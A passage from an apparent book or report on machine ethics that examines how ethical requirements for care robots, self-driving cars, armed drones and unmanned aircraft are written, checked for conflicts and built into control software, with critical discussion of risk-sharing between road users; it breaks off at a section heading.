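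*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention in one of nine rules for a rehabilitation robot. When a patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks for their input. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues intend this last check to come only after encouragement, to avoid needless interruptions, and leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary programming. The robot may therefore encourage a patient who stopped because of a sore knee before it checks for physical problems.

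### Two rules that cannot both be obeyed

An invented example is simple enough to check by hand. A building's security system controls the doors under two rules:

- Rule 1: when the fire alarm sounds, open the doors within 5 seconds.
- Rule 2: when the system detects an intruder, do not open the doors for 60 seconds.

A fire officer might write rule 1 and a security manager rule 2, and each is sensible on its own. Suppose the system detects an intruder at time 0 and the fire alarm sounds 10 seconds later. Rule 1 requires the doors to open between 10 and 15 seconds, but rule 2 forbids them to open before 60 seconds. The rules conflict whenever the alarm sounds within 55 seconds of the detection. If it sounds later, the system can wait for the lock to expire and still open the doors in time. The rules also conflict if the system detects the intruder just after the alarm, before the doors have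 opened.

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, explain how software can find such a clash. It first translates the rules into logic. If *f* is the time of the fire alarm, *i* the time of the detection and *d* a time when the doors open, the rules become:

- Rule 1: there is some *d* with *f* ≤ *d* ≤ *f* + 5.
- Rule 2: there is no *d* with *i* ≤ *d* ≤ *i* + 60.

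The software then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas. The solver looks for a history in which nobody has yet broken a rule, but one rule has just come into force and another blocks the response it requires. The values *i* = 0 and *f* = 10 give such a history. The software prints it as a timeline and highlights the clauses responsible. Feng and colleagues call this a "situational conflict", because the rules clash only in particular circumstances. Testers could easily miss it, since they would have to stage a break-in and a fire within the same minute to see it.

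Adding "unless the fire alarm is on" to rule 2 would not remove the clash. In this language, the software evaluates an exception when the trigger occurs, and the alarm was silent at time 0, so the ban would still run for its full 60 seconds. One repair that works is to lock the doors for 4 seconds at a time and keep renewing the lock until the minute is up, unless the fire alarm is on. The doors can then always open within 5 seconds of an alarm.

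This repair puts fire safety ahead of security. People inside may now face an intruder whom the locked doors would have kept out, and an intruder who knows the rule can get in by setting off the alarm. Rules with the opposite priority would sometimes lock people in a burning building, but they could also be consistent, and the checker would then pass them too. Someone has to choose between the two sets of rules and sign a record of the choice and the risks they accepted.

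ALMI has a real conflict of the same kind. Another of its rules requires a call to emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If a person has fallen and refused help, and the smoke alarm sounds within the next two minutes, the four-minute ban blocks the call. Calinescu and colleagues resolve this by cutting the ban to one minute. But this shortens the ban even when there is no fire, so a person who has clearly refused help is protected from an unwanted emergency call for only a minute. Renewing the one-minute ban until four minutes had passed, unless the smoke alarm sounded, would have preserved more of the person's autonomy.

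### What the checkers have found

Feng and colleagues tested their checker on nine case studies with 233 rules in all, for systems that included care robots, a hospital triage system and forest drones. Eight people wrote the rules: three engineers, a safety analyst, and one specialist each in ethics, law, philosophy and psychology. The checker took less than a minute per case study.

The abstract gives a total of 62 faults, but the results for each case study add up to 68. Twenty of these were situational conflicts and eight were redundant rules. In two cases the rules prevented a system from doing its job, and in 38 they failed to prevent something the group had identified as undesirable. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives only 40 faults for what appears to be the same set of 233 rules. The totals are therefore uncertain, but in the detailed results more than half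 the faults are gaps in the rules rather than contradictions. The checker can find a gap only if someone has first written down the concern that the rules fail to address.

All eight rule-writers were co-authors of the paper, though they worked separately from the checker's developers. The checker found 20 conflicts that the rule-writers had missed in a careful review by hand. This is fairly good evidence that the checker is useful, but no evidence that patients or passers-by would have wanted these rules.

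A checker can also miss conflicts that depend on what words mean. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) give the example of two low-battery rules that together require the system to mute its notifications and send the user a warning. The checker treats the two actions as unrelated names, so it misses the conflict. It would also have missed the door-lock clash if rule 2 had said "lock the doors" instead of "do not open the doors". Feng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 suggest links between terms in the nine case studies. It suggested 103, the rule-writers accepted 53, and with these the checker found 13 new faults. Six were rules that would lead to a violation whenever they came into force.

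Language models can also explain the faults. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) asked two small groups, which included experts in law, ethics and psychology, to repair sets of four rules containing deliberate faults. Both groups fixed everything within the 25 minutes allowed when a model explained the checker's output and suggested repairs, but only half without the model. Two groups are a very small sample, but the result is plausible because the raw output is a string of event names and clock ticks. However, a group in a hurry may accept the first repair suggested, and so decide who is made worse off without discussing it.

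The next step is to have the models draft the requirements. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems*, set up four copies of a model to write, criticise and document ethics requirements for two apps. They compared the drafts with lists drawn from a short interview with one expert per app. The drafts covered 54% of the expert's list for a sign-language translator and 88% for a detector of fake reviews. A single prompt to one model covered 62% for the translator and 75% for the detector. Of the 28 drafts for the translator, 16 matched nothing on the expert's list, but the four copies also contributed 12 new requirements that the researchers judged relevant.

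Yamani and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash to draft requirements, and today's more capable models would probably draft better ones. Those requirements would still rest on guesses about what wheelchair users want from a delivery robot, and the team could ask wheelchair users instead.

### A drone for casualties

Even unarmed military systems need ethical requirements. ATRACT is a British research project to develop a drone that advises medics on which battlefield casualties to treat first, but leaves the decision to them. *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, starts from the Ministry of Defence's five ethical principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. It adds three principles familiar from medical ethics: beneficence, justice and non-maleficence. Each heading has a list of tasks for the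 developers, who mark the section as complete, partly complete, incomplete or not applicable. A longer written audit supports the marks.

Some items are close to being requirements and others are a long way off. The tests in this table are illustrations and do not come from the checklist:

| Checklist item, in brief | A possible test |
|---|---|
| A badly wounded civilian comes before a less seriously wounded allied combatant | Show the system casualties with identical injuries in different clothing, and check that the ranking stays the same |
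| Medics can override the system | Time how long a medic wearing gloves takes to reject a recommendation |
| The system does not discriminate by race, sex or age | Compare error rates between groups, once someone has set the largest acceptable difference |
| Users respect human dignity | None, until someone says what would count as failing |

Lee and colleagues also ask whether flying the drone could draw enemy fire onto the medics, and whether a drone that also reports on its surroundings might become a source of intelligence and breach the Geneva Conventions. No triage rule would cover these questions. They also tell developers to consider whether and how consent comes into triage. Developers need a definite answer because many casualties, like ALMI's unconscious user, will be unable to consent.

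Lee and colleagues present the checklist as provisional and invite criticism. Its main weakness is that a tick beside "Justice" could be based on either a trial with hundreds of simulated casualties or a short conversation.

### How requirements go wrong

Teams often leave out the people who bear the risk. Lee and colleagues repeatedly tell developers to get feedback from medics, but have no item about asking former casualties or civilians who live where the drone would fly. The ALMI researchers did better by choosing the robot's tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Even when people are invited, the notation can make it hard for them to take part. The professionals who worked with Kolyakov and colleagues found an early version of the rule editor slow and frustrating, partly because it didn't flag misspelt or undefined terms, so they had to guess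 what was wrong. A newer version checks for these errors, and all four people who tested it worked faster with it.

A team can also replace a principle with whatever is easy to measure. ALMI's proxy for autonomy is a spoken yes or no. A person with dementia might say yes to please the robot, or no because it frightens them, and the robot would record either answer as valid.

Writing down each step of the translation makes such losses easier to spot. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network of sensors that patients wear. It traces autonomy to consent, then to a plain sentence that restricts monitoring to the vital signs the patient has authorised, and finally to a logical formula. Read literally, the formula applies only when the patient has consented to full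 tracking, so it sets no limit for the patients who most need one, those who agreed to less. Other parts of the model deal with partial consent. The sentence and the formula are in the same table, so a reviewer who knew some logic could quickly spot the mismatch.

Exceptions can make a rule ineffective. ALMI must tell its user about a meal within ten minutes of the scheduled time, unless the user is busy, in which case it reminds them later. The rule doesn't limit how much later, so a user who watched television all afternoon could miss lunch even though the robot had complied. The checker could find this gap only if someone had listed a missed meal as a concern. Exceptions are also very common. In Feng and colleagues' case studies, the rules for a dressing robot had 39 exceptions to 31 rules. Teams could count how often each exception applies in trials, and if one applies half the time,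 they should have to defend it as carefully as the rule.

### Values that resist the treatment

Charisi, Dennis and colleagues argued in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) that engineers can implement a general guideline only in a reduced form, under one interpretation. Dignity seems to lose the most in this reduction, since a care robot could knock before entering, close the curtains and never mention a resident's health in front of visitors, and still treat the resident as an object. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every conceivable situation. A critic could go further and say that checkable requirements do harm, because they let a team believe it has dealt with dignity.

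A requirement can be useful even if it doesn't capture the whole of a value. A speed limit prevents some dangerous driving without defining good driving, and rules for a care robot can exclude conduct that almost everyone would find degrading. For what the rules don't cover, engineers can rely on people's reactions. They might let residents live with the robot for a month and require that no more than a stated share of them want it removed. A tester can check that without a definition of dignity. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows how to turn SLEEC rules into logic that a robot can use, but concludes that the whole system still needs an ethical review.

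This reply is convincing for most of what people want from a machine. It is weaker for people who cannot easily report how they feel, such as those with advanced dementia, and it fails when people want something that only another person can give. No rule about the robot's behaviour will resolve a resident's complaint that nobody visits any more. Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling a project as a good outcome when the stakeholders cannot agree on the requirements or the technology cannot meet them. At this stage a care home can still decide to spend the money on staff instead.

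## Deciding how much risk is acceptable and who bears it

A delivery robot that meets every requirement its designers wrote will eventually hurt someone, so someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Engineers usually state this decision as a number. A hypothetical delivery fleet's target of no more than ten injuries per million encounters contains several ethical choices, though it looks purely technical. A death and a broken wrist each count as one injury. Because the target is a rate per encounter, a fleet that doubled in size could injure twice as many people and still meet it. The target also groups all passers-by together, which hides the much higher risk to people using wheelchairs and scooters.

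A target that compares a machine with people also depends on which people are used for the comparison. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain, notes that "average drivers" include people who are distracted or drunk. A car could beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive driver.

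### One taxi fleet, three tests

Suppose human-driven taxis in a city seriously injure 100 people a year, 80 of them in cars and 20 on bicycles. A company wants to replace them with driverless taxis that make the same journeys, and expects 75 serious injuries a year, 45 in cars and 30 on bicycles. Total serious injuries would fall by a quarter, but those to cyclists would rise by half.

A positive risk balance requires the new system to cause less harm overall than human drivers do. The taxis meet this criterion, and would still meet it if all 75 injured people were cyclists, because it is based on total harm regardless of who is injured.

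Another common test requires a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. French railway engineers call this GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") and apply it to the system as a whole. The taxis pass this version too. A regulator could instead apply the test to each group of road users, and the taxis would then fail because they injure more cyclists. If the regulator refused them, 35 more people in cars and ten fewer cyclists would be seriously injured each year.

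The "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test depends on the burden of further precautions and how much risk they would remove, not on a comparison with the past. Suppose the taxis could wait behind cyclists on narrow streets instead of overtaking, which would prevent 15 of the 30 cycling injuries and add a minute to the average journey. The company would probably have to do this, and cyclists would be safer than they are now. But if the only remaining precaution were very expensive and prevented one injury, the company could leave the number of injuries at 30, provided the cyclists' risk was not intolerable. ALARP can also stop a fleet that is safer for everybody than human drivers are, if the company has left out a cheap precaution.

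### Two ways past a cyclist

The same conflict can arise in a single second of driving. Suppose a self-driving car has two ways of passing a cyclist, and its software estimates the chance of a collision and the harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two gives each person's expected harm:

| | Cyclist | Occupant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre A | 1% × 0.8 = 0.0080 | 0.2% × 0.3 = 0.0006 | 0.0086 |
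| Manoeuvre B | 0.4% × 0.8 = 0.0032 | 2% × 0.3 = 0.0060 | 0.0092 |

A car that minimises total risk chooses A, while one that minimises the highest risk to any one person chooses B. That highest risk is 0.0080 under A, for the cyclist, and 0.0060 under B, for the occupant.

A causes about 7% less expected harm than B and half as many collisions. The argument for B is that the cyclist has no car body for protection and gains nothing from the car's journey, but B also multiplies the occupant's risk by ten.

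A demand for equal treatment can support either A or B. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert wanted pedestrians and vehicle occupants to receive the same consideration. That could mean counting a unit of harm equally whoever suffers it, which favours A, or making people's risks more equal, which favours B.

Some engineers rank road users instead. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes an earlier method that reduces the risk of the highest-ranked road user first and then works down the list. With the cyclist at the top, the car would choose B even if B helped the cyclist only slightly and greatly endangered the occupant.

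### A planner that weighs risks

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes working software from the Technical University of Munich that implements these choices. Ten times a second, the planner generates many possible paths for the car, estimates the risk each path imposes on each road user, and selects the path with the lowest cost.

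A neural network supplies the probabilities by predicting where other road users will go. For harm, the planner first calculates how sharply a collision would change each party's speed. For road user A, colliding with B, the change is

Δv = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos α)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle of collision. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by only 0.6. A formula fitted to American crash records then converts the change into a probability of serious injury, using different coefficients for people inside vehicles and people outside them. The planner ignores age and sex.

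The cost of a path has parts for progress and comfort as well as for risk. The risk part is

*J*_risk = *w*_B*J*_B + *w*_E*J*_E + *w*_M*J*_M − *w*_B*J*_R

where each *w* is a weight and each *J* represents an ethical principle:

- *J*_B is the average risk across road users, so reducing it reduces the total.
- *J*_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- *J*_M depends on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable.
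- *J*_R is a discount on the risk of people who are responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

The two manoeuvres tie on *J*_M, because the greatest possible harm is 0.8 in both. Geisslinger and colleagues present this term as priority for the worst-off, but unlike the worst-off rule above, it leaves out probability. A has a slightly lower average risk (0.0043 against 0.0046), but B has a much smaller difference in risk between the two people (0.0028 against 0.0074). The planner therefore chooses B unless the weight on equality is less than about a fifteenth of the weight on average risk.

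The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. It rejects any path above this limit if a path within it is available. If none is, it chooses by risk alone, without weighing progress or comfort. With a realistic limit, it would reject both A and B and stay behind the cyclist.

### Where the weights came from, and what they did

Geisslinger and colleagues gave the principles equal weights in their trial but thought society should set the real values. Geisslinger's later dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), tried to find them with an online survey. Participants answered nine questions about how to divide risk, without knowing which road user they would be. The 247 usable responses gave average weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for greatest possible harm. Most participants were men, many in their twenties,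 and Germans were heavily over-represented. Geisslinger acknowledges that the average is a compromise between widely varying answers and does not show a consensus.

With these weights the planner still chooses B. But if the cyclist had jumped a red light and the planner discounted their risk by half, it would switch to A. The discount may discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. It is also the hardest part of the planner to get right, because the car can't distinguish a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is fleeing danger.

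Geisslinger ran the planner with the survey weights, and versions that each followed a single principle, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The table shows the total harm from all the simulated collisions, with each person's harm between 0 and 1. The figures for other vehicles are the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

| What the planner minimises | Its own occupants | People in other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
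|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to do with risk | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Its occupants' risk only | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Total risk | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Differences in risk | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest possible harm | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, with survey weights | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

The combined planner more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users compared with the selfish planner. Harm to the vehicle's own occupants rose slightly, and harm to people in other vehicles rose by about a third. This is the taxi problem again, because total harm fell but two groups were worse off.

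The fairness terms seem to have contributed little. A planner that only minimised total risk did almost as well for vulnerable road users and had the lowest total, so most of their protection came from counting the risk to them at all. A planner that used only the greatest-harm term, to which survey participants gave about a third of the weight, did nearly as badly as one that ignored risk. Setting the ceiling at one in 100,000 had a larger effect, reducing the combined planner's total from 15.21 to 12.00 while leaving each group's share much the same.

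These results come from a difficult and artificial test. Some of the scenarios are deliberately dangerous. The other road users follow fixed paths and never react, so a car that slows down may be hit from behind by a driver who would have braked in real life. For the same reason, neither the original trial nor the dissertation could test the responsibility discount. There were few collisions, so small differences between the totals may be due to chance.

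### Risk from the other side of the windscreen

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) have since objected, in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, that the Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's own viewpoint. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may calculate that it has room to pull in while the other driver is unaware of it. They therefore had the car also estimate how uncertain other road users were about its next move.

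The simulations covered 683 scenarios at T-junctions, in merging lanes and on an American highway. When the car minimised the average of its own risk and the risk as others would see it, its own risk was 7.5% to 8.7% higher than when it minimised only its own, and the risk to each of the other road users was 8.4% to 22.3% lower. Minimising only the risk as others would see it gave the worst overall result of the three, because the car put itself in considerable danger without consistently reducing the others' risk much further.

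The car also became more assertive when it assumed that other drivers could predict its movements, and merged into a narrow gap that it otherwise avoided. That is fine if the assumption is right, but a car that overestimated how well others could predict its movements would cut in on people who weren't expecting it. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models for estimating it are still at an early stage.

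### The rules for driverless vehicles

Germany set out an early position in 2017, when its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving drew up 20 rules for the transport ministry. The commission's members included lawyers, engineers, philosophers and a bishop. The rules are recommendations, not law, though Traffic Technology Today reported that the cabinet adopted an action plan to implement them. Under the second rule, the state should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving ("a positive balance of risks"), and protecting individuals takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations.

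The commission said that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest before anyone knows which few people it will harm.

The Munich planner doesn't strictly meet this condition, because the benefits were unequal. Compared with the planner that ignored risk, harm fell by 23% for the car's occupants, 51% for people in other vehicles and 81% for vulnerable road users. Many people would think this better than an equal reduction, since the most exposed gained most. The vaccination analogy also works best for people who are sometimes in the car and sometimes on a bicycle. It works less well for a child who cycles to school and never rides in a driverless car, since that child is always among the people outside the car.

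As Geisslinger explains, binding European Union legislation from August 2022 forbids a fully automated vehicle from prioritising its occupants' lives over those of people outside. A manufacturer therefore couldn't defend manoeuvre A by arguing that it protects the customer, but could perhaps still defend it by arguing that it results in less total harm.

ISO's *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (ISO 39003, 2023) is much less demanding. It is international guidance on the ethical side of autonomous vehicle safety, and companies may certify themselves against it. ISO set no requirements for the outcomes of ethical decisions and recommended no method for reaching them, so two carmakers could both follow it even if their cars made different choices in the same situation. It also applies only to vehicles that can drive themselves anywhere, in all conditions, which excludes robotaxis confined to particular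 cities.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It requires the government to publish safety principles meant to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and that the roads are safer with them than without them. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers.

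The Department for Transport published ten draft safety principles for automated vehicles in June 2026. They include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and taking particular care around vulnerable road users. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The full regulatory framework is expected in late 2027, according to a summary of parliamentary correspondence by Beyond the Vote (2026).

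Under the sixth draft principle, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, which includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Elsewhere in the consultation, officials state that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The principle is weaker than that, because it implies a proportionate increase would be acceptable. For the invented taxis, a regulator would have to decide whether ten more injured cyclists a year is disproportionate to 35 fewer injured people in cars, and the draft contains no method for doing so.

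The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Trial fleets are so small that statistically significant results would take some time, and collision data would be available only after the vehicles were on the road. Officials would instead assess how each vehicle drives. They expect the roads to become safer overall if every vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver.

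A driving test is a reasonable way to catch bad driving but a poor way to catch a transfer of risk between road users. Geisslinger found that the selfish and combined planners drove so similarly that the difference was hardly noticeable in any one scenario, so an examiner in the passenger seat could easily pass both cars. The difference appeared only in the totals, where vulnerable road users suffered more than twice as much harm under the selfish planner as under the combined one.

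### People who never agreed

A passenger agrees to a driverless car's risks, at least loosely, by getting in, but a cyclist beside it has not agreed to them, which was one of Menon and Alexander's objections to transferring risk. Geisslinger considered requiring everyone's consent in advance but rejected it as impossible for individual decisions, because a car that plans ten times a second has no time to ask. People might instead consent to the principles behind the decisions, and the survey was a first attempt to find out which principles they would accept.

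A survey of 247 people is no substitute for the consent of everyone on the street. Letting customers choose their car's ethical settings would be worse, because they would benefit from their own choice. Research that Geisslinger and colleagues cite found that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the harm to others, so manufacturers would have a commercial reason to offer manoeuvre A.

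The German commission relies on a kind of hypothetical consent, arguing that people would have agreed beforehand to rules that lowered their own risk. This is a good argument when everyone's risk falls, but it gives cyclists no reason to accept the taxis in the invented example, which raise their risk. A legislature can still approve such a fleet on the public's behalf, as it approves roads that will predictably kill some of their users. But cyclists can't realistically opt out of sharing the street, so the company should at least have to show that it looked for ways to avoid the increase, such as having the taxis wait behind cyclists.

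### The case for early release

Delay also harms people. In the June consultation, the Department for Transport cites research by the American robotaxi company Waymo covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. These figures come from one company on American roads.

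If driving seriously injures 1,000 people a year in some region, and driverless cars could do a tenth of that driving with 85% fewer serious injuries, each year of delay would mean 85 serious injuries that could have been avoided. The department rejected a standard above careful and competent partly because it expected a stricter one to delay the benefits. Some respondents thought the proposed standard unambitious and feared that it would reduce public acceptance. The German commission suggested that introducing more highly automated systems may be ethically required if it can reduce harm.

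The argument is much weaker for cars that are not yet safer than people. Suppose a company released its cars too soon and they caused 20 extra serious injuries a year for two years, but the experience brought the 85% reduction forward by a year. Early release would prevent 85 injuries and cause 40, so it would be better on totals alone. But the 40 would be mostly different people from the 85, and nobody would have asked them. The British standard rules this out, because a vehicle must be able to drive safely before the government authorises it. The German test probably does too, though a company might argue that its cars "promise" less harm in the long run.

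### When the estimates are too rough to rank people

All of this assumes that engineers can estimate harm well enough to compare one person's risk with another's. The German commission doubted this in 2017, when there was no reliable way to assess an accident's consequences. Differences too small for any planner to detect with confidence can change which of the two manoeuvres is selected. If the occupant's harm is 0.26 instead of 0.3, minimising the total selects B. If the cyclist's chance of a collision under A is 0.7% instead of 1%, minimising the worst-off person's risk selects A.

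The Munich planner has known errors of this kind. It allows for uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not for mistakes in detecting them or in locating its own car. With each of the three single-principle versions, the highest risk estimates were lower for the car's own occupants than for other road users, yet the occupants suffered the most harm. Geisslinger attributes this mainly to collisions with fixed objects and the edge of the road, which only the planner's own car could hit.

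However, a team can't avoid the problem by declining to estimate risk. A planner's choice of distance and speed when passing a cyclist divides the risk between the cyclist and the occupant, whether or not anyone has estimated it. Rough estimates were also useful in the simulations, where accounting for risk cut total harm by almost half. That is good evidence for using them to stay out of danger, but much weaker evidence for using them to choose between two people when the estimates are close.

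Engineers could program a self-driving car to treat two manoeuvres as equally risky unless their estimated risks differ by more than the likely error. They could settle ties with a rule published in advance, such as favouring people outside the car. They could also check the estimates against injuries recorded once the cars are in use, counted separately for each group of road users. But for the first few years, most fleets will be too small for those counts to show whether cyclists are worse off.

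## Building ethical rules into the machine and checking them

After a team has written its ethical requirements and decided how to share out the risk, it has to make the machine act on them. A fixed limit in the ordinary control software, such as a top speed near pedestrians, is often enough. Machine ethicists have tried a more ambitious approach, adding a separate component that compares possible actions on ethical grounds before the machine acts. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor blocks actions that break a rule. Alan Winfield's consequence engine predicts what each action would lead to. An aircraft-control program from the University of Liverpool ranks the available plans and chooses the least bad one, and its designers proved that it does so. All three are more than ten years old, but researchers still build on them.

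### The ethical governor

Arkin named the governor after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. It sits between the software that decides what an armed drone should do and the hardware that does it. A proposed strike goes through five steps:

1. The governor turns data from sensors, maps and intelligence into statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It checks how confidently the drone has identified the target. If the confidence is below a threshold set before the mission, it blocks the strike.
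3. It checks every active prohibition from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the strike.
4. It looks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If no rule positively requires the strike, the drone doesn't fire, even though nothing forbids it.
5. It estimates proportionality. It tries combinations of weapon and release position, discards any that break a prohibition, and looks for the one likely to do the least collateral damage. It then checks that damage against the target's military importance, on a scale from 1 to 5.

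At level 1 the governor permits no collateral damage. At level 5, for the most important targets, it permits even "high" damage, the top category, so the table sets no upper limit for them. Arkin's team made up the values for the demonstration, and a table like this is a crude substitute for the legal judgement a commander has to make.

The team tested the governor on a simulated drone whose control software proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered at a funeral inside an area where the drone was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the strike because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a point where the drone could release a 500-pound bomb without damaging either building, and allowed the strike even though it might kill the people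 in the taxi.

Dennis and Fisher point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) that Arkin's team assumed targets could be accurately identified in war, and gave the governor the targets' identities as part of each simulated scenario. The demonstrations therefore show only that the rules worked when this information was correct.

Missing information is a particular problem. If the drone can't identify a target, the governor blocks the strike, which is the safe response. But if a cemetery is missing from the map, the governor presumably has no record of a nearby landmark, so the prohibition doesn't apply and the strike can go ahead. A safety engineer would want the governor to require positive evidence that the surroundings are clear of landmarks, as it does for the target's identity.

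Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers get "little or no feedback" from the US Defense Department after handing in a project, and that he didn't know whether the department meant to use the governor. He later adapted the design for people with Parkinson's disease, who can lose control of their facial muscles, which means carers may misread them. In the version Winfield and colleagues describe, a robot detects raised voices, detects when the patient stands up to leave, and can warn that a medicine has caused a reaction before. These cues are much easier to detect than whether somebody is a combatant.

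### The consequence engine

The governor can only apply rules that somebody has already written. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, instead gave a robot a simulator to predict how each of its possible actions would affect itself and others.

Their example is a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible moves, and the simulator scores the danger of each, with 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into the hole:

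| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves forward and to the right and bumps into the person, which an ordinary rule against collisions would forbid.

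Winfield and colleagues built this with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software, and a second e-puck that couldn't detect it stood in for the person. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so in the half second between decisions it could simulate 300 seconds, enough to look ten seconds ahead for each of 30 possible moves. The robot rescued the other e-puck by driving at it, so that the other's own collision avoidance turned it away from the hole.

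With one e-puck in danger, the robot saved it in every run. Winfield and colleagues then added a second e-puck, placed so that both would be in danger at about the same time. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post named after the paper, Winfield (2014) reports that over 33 runs the robot saved both e-pucks in three, one in 16, and neither in 14.

In those 14 runs it had enough time to save one e-puck. Videos showed it setting off towards one, detecting that the other was also in danger, and changing course until it was too late to save either. It succeeded when small differences in starting position and timing led it to detect one danger clearly before the other.

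Winfield and colleagues left out a rule for breaking ties, arguing that ethicists should choose it. It is reasonable to leave the choice of whom to save to ethicists, but making the robot finish a rescue it has begun is ordinary engineering. The engine did not store its previous decision, so it decided afresh every half second. If it had picked one e-puck at random and stuck to that choice, it would probably have saved at least one in nearly every run.

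The design also has limits that better programming of this kind wouldn't remove. The robot relied on an overhead tracking system for the position of everything, and the simulator modelled the other e-pucks as continuing in a straight line. Dennis and Fisher add that simulating movement can predict a fall but not a loss of autonomy, and would probably help little in predicting a breach of privacy within a family.

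### An aircraft that takes the least bad plan

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues at Liverpool wanted a system that a regulator could certify. For *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, they wrote a program, called an agent, to make the high-level decisions for an unmanned civil aircraft. In normal flight the agent follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air. If no plan applies, or the plans it has tried aren't working, it requests more from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and each concern's rank depends on the phase of flight.

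In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. The planner offers three sites. A higher rank means a more serious violation:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
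| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent first compares the sites by their most serious violation, which rules out the field with people. The other two sites tie at rank 4, so it compares their next most serious violations and lands on the road.

This method ignores how likely a violation is and how much harm it would do. The agent would reject a field where it had a one-in-a-million chance of hitting somebody, even if the alternative was certain to cut off a town's electricity. The Munich car planner would avoid that mistake because it multiplies probability by harm. But the ranking is short enough for a regulator to read, and simple enough for a computer to check every decision the agent could make.

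### What the proof covers

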